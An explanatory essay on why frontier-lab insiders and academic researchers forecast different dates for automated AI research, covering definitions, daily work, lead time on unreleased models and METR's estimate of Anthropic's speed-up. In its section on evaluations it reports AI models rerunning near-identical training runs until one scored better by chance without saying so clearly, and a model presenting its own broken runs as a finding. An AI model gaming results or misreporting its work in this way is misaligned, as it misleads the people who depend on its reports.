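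One of the 39 tasks comes close to AI research. AI would have to take a one-sentence research question, run a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further help. Respondents expected this in more than ten years but before 2047. They expected automation of the whole occupation of AI researcher, which includes finding the question, after 2047. Either date could reasonably count as the survey's forecast for automated AI research. OpenAI similarly distinguishes its intern, which works on tasks that people define, from its full researcher.

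### One forecaster, four dates

Suppose a forecaster called Ana has a single view of the future. She expects that by 2029 a lab will have a model that chooses and carries out research projects while people check its work. By 2033 the lab would rather rely on its AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By 2036 AI can outperform good professionals in the last few desk jobs, but it costs too much to run and the best version isn't for sale, so a product meeting LEAP's conditions doesn't appear until 2039. Robots that can replace the last plumbers and surgeons arrive in 2060.

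Suppose Ana expects OpenAI's automated AI researcher in 2029, the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2033, LEAP's AGI in 2039 and the automation of every occupation in 2060. Ben agrees with her about everything, but if a journalist asks Ana about OpenAI's milestone and Ben about LEAP's, they will seem to be ten years apart. Asking different questions can also hide a real disagreement. If a more sceptical forecaster expects OpenAI's milestone in 2033, and the journalist asks Ana about the Superhuman AI Researcher instead, both will answer 2033.

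The longer a forecaster expects to wait between one milestone and the next, the more definitions matter. Definitions alone could explain the 22 years between OpenAI's 2028 goal and the LEAP experts' 2050 only if a forecaster expected commercial AGI to arrive 22 years after a supervised AI researcher. That view is coherent, but it leaves little room for an intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues expect the milestones to come close together. They name 2027 as the likely year for the Superhuman AI Researcher and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. For them, switching definitions changes the date by perhaps a year or two.

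Most surveyed researchers seem to expect slower change. The median respondent to the Expert Survey gave only a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. If insiders and surveyed researchers disagree about this, they could give the same date for OpenAI's milestone and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart. Part of the gap would then be a real disagreement about what happens after AI research is automated.

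### Where the gap remains

Forecasts differ even when everyone answers the same question, so definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. When LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public about eight-hour software tasks, the public's median date was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. The groups disagreed mostly about the pace of progress after 2026. Asked that spring for the longest tasks AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, all three gave medians between three and three and a half hours. LEAP doesn't report lab staff separately, so these results can't show whether insiders' forecasts differ from those of all three groups.

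The Expert Survey offers a rough comparison of industry and academia. Grace and colleagues checked whether several characteristics, including where people worked, were linked to their views about human-level AI, and most showed no statistically significant link. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia did expect machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did, so the survey could detect differences of that size, at least between large groups. But the workplace data came from a sample of only 369 respondents, and "industry" covers far more than the frontier labs.

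Field and colleagues gave lab researchers and academics the same definition, and the lab researchers still saw a clearer path. But "meaningfully contribute" is vague, so people may have pictured different systems. The PhD student who doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field was applying a far higher standard than the definition's. Some of the divide in these interviews could therefore also come from people interpreting the same definition differently.

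The early and late forecasts that match most closely are probably those for Lifland and colleagues' Superhuman AI Researcher and the Expert Survey's AI researcher occupation. Both describe AI that does the whole job without human help, and neither requires it to be for sale. Lifland and colleagues' likely year is at least twenty years earlier than the surveyed researchers' date, even though the Superhuman AI Researcher may well be the harder milestone. But the surveyed researchers answered in October 2023, three years before Lifland and colleagues, and the survey's date had already moved by 25 years since the previous survey.

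## How research in a frontier lab differs from research in a university

AI researchers in frontier labs and universities can have quite different jobs. A lab researcher may spend the week trying to raise a model's score on a set of coding problems, while a university researcher works out whether an odd result deserves a paper. If each pictures their own job when asked how soon AI will automate AI research, the lab researcher could honestly give an earlier date. That might explain some of the disagreement that remains when both use the same definition of automated AI research.

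### The same tasks in two workplaces

Because a frontier lab sells models, its researchers often work toward a goal someone else has chosen, such as fewer mistakes on long software tasks or the same quality with less computing power. A researcher edits a large shared codebase, trains a model on a cluster of chips and compares its score with the old model's. If the change helps a small model, the team tries it on a larger one. The company may never publish the result.

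A university researcher has to find a question as well as answer it. The question must be new, matter to other researchers and be answerable with a handful of chips. The code can be rough, because perhaps nobody will run it again after publication. The researcher then has to write the paper and persuade anonymous reviewers that the result is new and important, which can take longer than the experiments.

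Most real jobs lie somewhere between these two. Many academics try to beat a benchmark score, and labs employ people to explore ideas without a product in mind. The jobs may differ most in the work of running experiments. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers on behalf of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Those who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, but those directly involved in large experiments found it a serious challenge, and one painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs.

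Current AI does best at tasks whose results a program can check quickly and with little compute. A programmer can find out within minutes whether a bug fix makes a failing test pass or whether a change makes the code faster. It takes longer to find out whether a research question was worth asking, since reviewers may disagree and researchers in the field may take years to reach a consensus.

This comes largely from how labs train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. A lab can collect thousands of coding tasks that come with automatic tests. It can't easily do the same for research judgement, because a single example might take a year of work and need a panel of experts to score it. Some decisions inside labs are hard to train on for the same reason. When a lab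 chooses the settings for a new model's largest training run, it gets one result after weeks or months, and it can't afford to repeat the run a thousand times to teach an AI how to choose.

Some forecasts depend heavily on this difference. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. It gave a slightly less than 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028.

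How much the difference matters depends on how much of research is software engineering. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, assumes that much of it is, such as optimising complex software and testing new ways to train models. A list for a university would also include finding a new question and getting the answer through peer review.

### What researchers expected in 2024

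Three of Owen's eight interviewees worked at large industry labs or had recently left one, and two were graduate students. The others worked on open-source models or at a start-up. Owen divided their research into the tasks below, leaving out communication and reading other people's work, and used their comments to judge how hard each task would be to automate.

| Task | Example | How hard to automate, as of 2024 |
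|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Detailed planning | Turning an idea into a list of experiments | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing a first working version | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Making an existing system faster | Unclear |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error and fixing it | Easier |
| Organising large training runs | Allocating chips, investigating hardware faults | Unclear |
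| Monitoring training runs | Noticing that a run has gone wrong | Easier |
| Analysing results | Deciding whether a result supports the hypothesis | Harder |

Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are vital, but their descriptions suggest that they spend little time on these alone. Owen gives no percentage, partly because people also plan while they read papers and design experiments. Engineering and debugging took far longer. One interviewee said that debugging was about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work.

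Owen asked what would happen over the five years to 2029. All eight expected AI to automate coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or analyse results, but they disagreed about how much it would automate. Two expected agents that could write code and run experiments from a description in ordinary language, and said these could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The other two expected only a modest effect on research, and one of them thought even a 20–50% gain in productivity was optimistic.

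Owen's interviewees also disagreed about how useful the same AI would be. Owen asked them to imagine an agent that could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as swapping one component of a language model for a more efficient version, retraining the model and measuring the result. One interviewee, who had spent at least a month on such experiments, thought the agent would automate 60% of their time. Another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

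The two pessimists may therefore have expected much the same AI as everyone else but thought it would help less. Eight interviews are too few to show whether lab staff and academics differ in this way, but they do show how differences in daily work can lead to different forecasts.

### What AI has taken over since

By late 2026, less than halfway through those five years, AI had taken over much of the implementation. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, adds in *Automating AI Research* that people increasingly use AI to write the tests and check the code too. Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI also run some experiments from written instructions, as the two optimists had expected. People still do most of the choosing and interpreting, as all eight had expected.

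AI has done better at performance engineering than the interviewees' doubts suggested. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system called TTT-Discover, which in January 2026 improved a piece of chip-level code from the protein-folding program AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human version. The engineers who set the task thought its strategy was similar to the best humans' strategy, "but executed better". The system could try many versions because a computer can measure the speed of such code automatically.

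### Having ideas and carrying them out

Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to have more trouble coming up with ideas than carrying them out. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants credit AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. But people made some of the deepest contributions, including Muon, a new method of adjusting a model during training, which cut the training time by 21%.

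Having good ideas also takes two skills, thinking of candidates and having the research taste to pick out the good ones. Two of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought that picking was the bottleneck, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones.

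Suppose an AI produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and each costs $1,000 to test. Testing them all costs $1 million, or $100,000 per good idea. A researcher with good taste might choose 50 that include five of the good ones, which would cost $50,000 to test, or $10,000 per good idea. In this example, taste makes each good idea ten times cheaper to find. A lab with enough chips could manage without it as long as each test stayed cheap, but a university department probably could not.

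This may be why the professor and the PhD student in the study disagreed about how much AI could do, although both are academics. The professor imagined AI searching through design choices, which is close to what a lab does when it is trying to raise a score. The student was thinking about ideas that change the direction of a field, which can't be identified by a score. Even if they agreed about what AI can do, they could disagree about how much of research that covers.

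Carrying out ideas isn't a solved problem either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method, and gave each 3,000 hours of AI chip time. They compared the results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after Owen and Bye allowed for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

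Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and neither reported this clearly. Newer models that had apparently memorised the paper still fell short of its results, as did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that agents were not ready for open-ended work (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology).

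The models failed at Owen and Bye's task even though it had a clear score and plenty of computing power. This is some evidence against the idea that AI can automate any task with a clear score. Anthropic's agents did far better on a different scored problem, so a clear score may be necessary but not sufficient. However, Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too.

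### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its own employees' jobs. Its work includes both tasks with clear answers and tasks that need judgement, though it is neither a frontier lab nor a university. In an October 2026 round described by Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

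Epoch graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and the models may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job.

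The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Epoch had already dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

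In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. One lab researcher had told Field and colleagues that human time would stop limiting progress once models could rank their own answers, which models had only recently begun to do. Hong's evidence suggests that they still rank their own research poorly.

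An AI that passed every test might still not replace the employee. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher who ran an earlier trial on his own tasks, expected AI to manage them by the end of the decade. But he says in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* that he doesn't expect to lose his job by early 2029.

### A task list for AI research

An average score doesn't show which parts of a job AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a detailed list of the tasks in a frontier lab. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations, and its entry for computer researchers includes tasks as vague as solving problems "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times, and took particular care with tasks that need taste, such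 as deciding whether to scale up a training method.

Epoch used its own judgement to rate each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Some tasks may turn out not to matter. For example, a team of AI researchers might never need to write a memo.

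The list covers only frontier labs, but the same approach can compare a lab researcher with an academic. Suppose Ruth works at a lab and Karim at a university, each for 40 hours a week, and both use the same AI system. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Task | Share AI takes over | Ruth's hours | Taken over | Karim's hours | Taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 80% | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
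| Running and monitoring experiments | 60% | 8 | 4.8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Analysing results | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Choosing questions and planning | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Reading and writing papers | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Meetings, teaching and answering reviewers | 0% | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | 23.2 | 40 | 15 |

The AI does 58% of Ruth's weekly work and about 38% of Karim's. The gap between them depends a lot on the assumptions. If AI could do 80% of the reading and writing instead of 30%, the shares would be about 61% and 49%.

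### Does the work explain the gap?

If AI takes over another ten percentage points of Karim's week each year, he will reach Ruth's 58% in about two years. That delay is noticeable but small compared with the twenty years or more between the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher and the Expert Survey's date for automating the occupation.

For full automation, the mix of tasks should matter even less. Both jobs include choosing good questions, so AI can't take over all of either until it can do that. Ruth and Karim are also forecasting the same event, the automation of AI research in general, so how they spend their own weeks shouldn't change the answer, though it could affect what they expect. Ruth has watched AI take over most of her work and may assume the rest will follow soon, while Karim has seen less change and may doubt it. The slow tasks that remain could also hold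 back the whole process, and people disagree about how much.

Three findings count against this explanation. Owen's interviewees did different kinds of work, yet they largely agreed about which tasks were hard and disagreed about when AI would be able to do them. Five of the nine academics in Field and colleagues' study were PhD students, who probably spend much of their time writing code, but the academics were still more doubtful than the lab researchers. Neither LEAP nor the Expert Survey found a clear difference between academics and people in industry as a whole.

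Lab work may be harder to automate than university work. One of Owen's interviewees spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters that a typical paper would never mention, so models have few examples to learn from. Another pointed out that getting systems to run at very large scale often means doing things nobody has done before. A PhD student's small experiment resembles thousands of published ones, so it might be easier to automate in that respect.

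A better test would be to ask researchers in labs and universities how they divide their time, how much of each task AI does for them, and when they expect AI to do the whole job. If the kind of work researchers do affects their forecasts, a lab researcher and an academic who divide their time similarly should give similar dates. Epoch suggests using its task list to survey researchers about how much AI helps with each task, but nobody appears to have combined such a survey with forecasts.

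## How much earlier insiders see new models

Lab staff may expect automated AI research sooner than other researchers do because they use unreleased models that are better than the public ones. On this argument, their earlier dates reflect knowledge that outsiders lack.

Toner and colleagues found that lab researchers often begin working with a new model before its release. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), this appears to have happened with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Unreleased models can also be much better than public ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company decided not to make generally available, reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model. But a short head start justifies only a small change in a forecast, not a gap of many years between insiders' forecasts and those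 of surveyed researchers.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose a lab's employees see each new model four months before the public. An employee and a professor agree that it takes three years to get from a model as good as the lab's newest to an automated AI researcher. On 1 January 2027, the employee looks at the newest model and forecasts 1 January 2030. The professor can see only the model the employee was using on 1 September 2026. That model is four months of progress behind the newest one, so the professor thinks the goal is three years and four months away and forecasts 1 May 2030.

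If the public always sees what insiders saw L months earlier, an outsider who ignores this lead time gives a date that is L months too late, but one who knows L can subtract it to get the insider's date. This works even if progress speeds up or stalls, provided both people expect the same path to the goal.

A lead of months therefore can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's goal is at least about two years earlier than the LEAP experts' forecasts, so lead time alone could explain the difference only if OpenAI were about two years ahead of the public without the experts realising it.

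### Documented lead times

Labs rarely announce when their staff started using a model, and people who estimate lead times start and stop the clock at different points.

| Model | From | To | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Available inside OpenAI | Public release | 6 months |
| GPT-4 | End of the main training run | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Existence of the Q* project, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | 10 months |
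| Claude Mythos Preview | Widespread use inside Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Published test results, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Same | Public measurements of Claude Fable 5, by 17 June 2026 | At most about 16 weeks |

The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI, which reported spending that time on safety research, risk assessment and further development. The seven-month and ten-month figures come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck on Redwood Research's blog. The figure for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, is probably too high, because Buck counts from when the Q* project is known to have existed, and the project's early results may have been much weaker than the model OpenAI released.

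Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic gave its staff an early version after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later it published the test results, but outside the company only selected partners could use the model, for cyber defence. The public had to wait for Claude Fable 5, which *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) treats as Mythos's public counterpart. Fable 5 had a score by 17 June, according to a data snapshot in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). If Fable 5 was at least as good as the early Mythos, Anthropic's staff were no more than about four months ahead of the public.

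In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton estimated the lead in capability instead of time. METR's November assessment charted Anthropic's public and internal models, placing each internal model at the date when most employees could use it. Brinton compared the best internal model with the best public one on every day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on AECI, the chart's capability index. That is a lead of four months if the index rises by 15 points a year, or two months if it rises by 30.

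The oldest of these cases have the longest lead times, and Buck thinks competition has since pushed labs to release models soon after testing them. But there are very few cases, and long delays are probably more likely to become public than short ones.

Buck also tried to estimate how useful all of a lab's private information, including its training methods and safety research, would be for making AI safer. Buck's median guess is that joining a lab would be as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the lab staff Buck asked gave similar answers. The estimate doesn't cover how useful the information would be for forecasting dates. Buck talks to lab researchers all the time, so a typical survey respondent might be further behind the labs than Buck is.

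Some of the staff's advantages last after a model's release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that labs often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal research system may be able to run code on the company's servers. Staff can also use far more computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, compares a 36-hour research run of 31 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) with the roughly 3 million that a $200-a-month subscriber could use in the same time. At list prices, the 31-million-token run costs about $1,250. A university group could pay for one such run to see what the model can do, but probably couldn't pay for one per student every week.

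If private models explained the gap, outsiders should reach the insiders' dates once they had seen the same models. By the time LEAP's experts answered in spring 2026, labs had presumably released most of the models their staff were using when OpenAI and Hassabis gave their dates in 2025. The experts' answers still implied a date years later than the insiders'. Some work from 2025 may have remained secret, as o1 did for months, but it would have to be very important to explain so large a difference. The AI Futures Project also reached its early date from outside the labs.

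### Knowing the rate of progress

The employee and the professor agreed about how quickly AI would improve. If the employee privately knows that progress has sped up, their forecast dates can be much further apart.

Suppose an automated AI researcher would score 60 points higher on some index than today's best model. Closing that gap takes four years at 15 points a year, but only two at 30. Someone who knows that the rate has doubled will give a date two years earlier than someone who doesn't, whereas seeing new models four months early changes the date by only four months.

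| Points still to gain | Wait at 15 points a year | Wait at 30 points a year | Effect of knowing the rate | Effect of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 60 | 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 4 months |
| 300 | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years | 4 months |

Private knowledge of the rate of progress changes a forecast more when the goal is further away, so it explains gaps of several years better than lead time does. But if a forecaster who expected automated AI research in 24 years learned that progress was twice as fast as they had thought, they would still expect it to take 12 years, well past 2028. To bring the forecast down to two years, progress would have to be twelve times as fast, or the forecaster would have to believe that it will keep accelerating, which nobody can observe in advance, even from inside a lab.

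Insiders could well have known about a change of pace before outsiders did. METR reported Anthropic's speed-up only in November 2026, and the company's staff may have noticed it months earlier. A lab also has records that would help explain a speed-up, such as how much computing power each activity uses. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate some of these figures from public sources, though presumably only roughly.

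Staff can also feel the change in their own work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in a September 2026 post that having GPT-6 Astra before its general release was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" (quoted in Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). He said productivity had risen so much that the team moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a product, and shipping software early isn't the same as automating research. Still, someone who has just moved their own plans forward has some reason to bring other forecasts forward too.

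But even insiders who have the data can be unsure what the rate is. METR reported that much of Anthropic's confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's researchers were uncertain too. When Mythos Preview scored above the previous trend, Anthropic had to decide whether AI had sped up its research or something else had caused the jump. It concluded that the cause was something else, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. METR had read a private version of the company's report, and apparently still found the evidence less reassuring than Anthropic did.

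Private knowledge of a breakthrough could also change a forecast by years. Someone who thinks that AI research needs a new idea, and that finding it could take decades, would be badly wrong if a lab already had the idea. OpenAI's staff may have had this kind of private knowledge during the company's early work on reasoning models. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data, may be a smaller example. Buck says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before Google DeepMind published them. Both secrets eventually came out, so breakthroughs would keep insiders' and outsiders' forecasts years apart only if labs kept finding new ones before outsiders learned about the last.

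Inside information can also be a reason to expect automated AI research later. Buck believes OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning for agents on tasks with many steps wouldn't be enough for massive gains. Other things being equal, anyone who knew this should have given a later date than outsiders did. Lab staff can also be surprised. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was better than most people at American labs had expected.

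### Whether labs will keep their best models private

The limit on how much lead time can explain depends on labs continuing to release models. Of the people Field and colleagues interviewed, ten leaned towards thinking labs would keep research-capable models secret, and four leaned towards thinking labs would release them. Another six had mixed views, including three who thought it would depend on the company. The study's abstract reports a broader claim, with 17 of all 25 interviewees expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for themselves.

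The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a lab can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own research. Six mentioned security. Rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers, a method known as distillation, so one PhD student expected labs to keep a large model private and sell smaller ones distilled from it. Outsiders would then see new releases regularly without learning how good the best model was.

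Ten interviewees mentioned money as a reason labs might not keep their models secret. A start-up founder thought people overrated the chances of secrecy, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and investors want to see growing revenue. Seven expected the government to step in, and one lab researcher imagined that "the FBI would raid them". Six thought some companies' business models or culture would favour openness. Four argued labs would gain more by selling AI to companies that know other fields, and three doubted labs could keep their advantage secret even if they tried.

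After these interviews, Anthropic withheld its best model, Mythos Preview, from the general public for a time but still published a detailed report on it. The interviewees' financial argument has held up fairly well, since Anthropic released a strong public model within four months.

More of the pressure may now come from the labs' own staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources who described a growing gap between AI's power and people's control over it. According to Parekh's summary of the article, many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models. Some people in the debate want to keep future models for internal use only, while others question whether to train them at all. The sources' fears aren't company policy, and both companies released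 new flagship models that autumn.

### What a longer lead would change

If a lab stopped releasing models, its insiders' lead over outsiders would grow by a month every month. After two years, insiders would have seen two years of progress that outsiders hadn't, and that alone could explain a two-year gap between their forecasts. Outsiders would find it harder to correct for the lead, because they usually learn how long it was only when the model comes out. They would also lose their best way to measure the rate of progress, since that takes a series of models to compare.

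Patel expects the lead to grow. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building safety filters, dealing with lawyers and cloud partners, and training the model to make slides. A lab racing to improve its own AI might see this work as a waste of time. It might also fear the public's reaction once each release threatens another group of office workers. Buck expects competition to shorten the lead at first. If one company's AI then sped up its research enough to put it well ahead of its rivals, the company would have less need to release anything.

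The same lead also matters more when progress is faster. With a four-month lead, insiders have seen 5 points of progress that outsiders haven't if the rate is 15 points a year, and 20 points if it is 60. An outsider who knew about the acceleration would still be only four months late in forecasting the date, but one who didn't might expect 60 more points to take four years instead of one.

Patel's remedy is to forbid a lab from using a model to build its successor until outsiders have had public access to the model for at least 90 days. Amodei had proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, without requiring a public release.

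### How private knowledge spreads

Some information gets out before a lab intends it to. According to Build Fast with AI, a badly configured website exposed internal documents about Mythos on 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced the model. Buck also often hears gossip about one lab from friends at another, and estimates that a lab's technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outside researcher like Buck does not. An employee may therefore know a lot about one lab and only rumours about the rest.

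Many staff who leave a lab join another one and take their knowledge with them. One reader who replied to Buck thought that much more information flows between labs than from labs to the public. If so, insiders at competing companies may share an understanding of AI progress that academics lack.

Rivals can also rediscover a lab's methods. In yaroslavvb's comparison of benchmark scores, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched GPT-5.4 about 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 was released. This suggests that the leading labs don't have secret methods that put them years ahead. But developers of open models often use distillation, which works only on models they can query, so rivals might take longer to catch up with a model that a lab never released.

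In the spring of 2026, outside evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees for the later assessment of Anthropic. The team still lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models.

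Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders now have METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, but they can't check most of the evidence behind it.

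## Internal evidence that AI is speeding up research

Staff at frontier labs also know how much of their own work they hand over to AI, and how quickly scores on the company's internal tests rise with new models. If AI is already speeding up the work that produces better models, insiders have some reason to expect it to take over the rest soon. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside check on this kind of knowledge.

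### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied how much Anthropic's research had sped up. The team interviewed staff and went through internal records of benchmark scores, training runs, headcount and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on the records and what staff told it.

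METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

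The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They drew on confidential evidence as well as the index. The team said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

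The finding is limited to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a way to grade the result. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was uncertain how far the gains carry over to other work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this limit and said Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Even in programming, performance on well-specified tasks can differ greatly from performance on other work. When METR (2025) had an agent attempt some real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review. A benchmark that used only the automatic tests would have counted many of the rejected attempts as successes.

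### How firm the estimate is

The 1.9 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because capability has no natural unit, so someone has to decide whether going from 80% to 90% on an old benchmark is a bigger step than going from 10% to 20% on a new one. Depending on the answer, the same scores can show almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling in the pace of progress. Anthropic's models also now score close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

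Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The shape of the rise is also debatable. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. One that fitted quite well had a sudden jump when Mythos Preview arrived, then progress at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. METR had rejected the idea that there was *only* a jump. The difference between a jump and a steeper line matters to forecasters because only a steeper line keeps adding to the gain. dprkay guessed that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times.

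The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 may have come from reinforcement learning rather than from AI agents. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, since agents were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up in 2024, but the one they had in late 2025 was of similar size, so the company may simply have been getting the same benefit a year later. In that case, its progress would have no particular reason to speed up again.

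### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

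One researcher told METR in an interview that staff now test many more ideas, including some they would once have dropped because the coding took a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share, according to Brinsa. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

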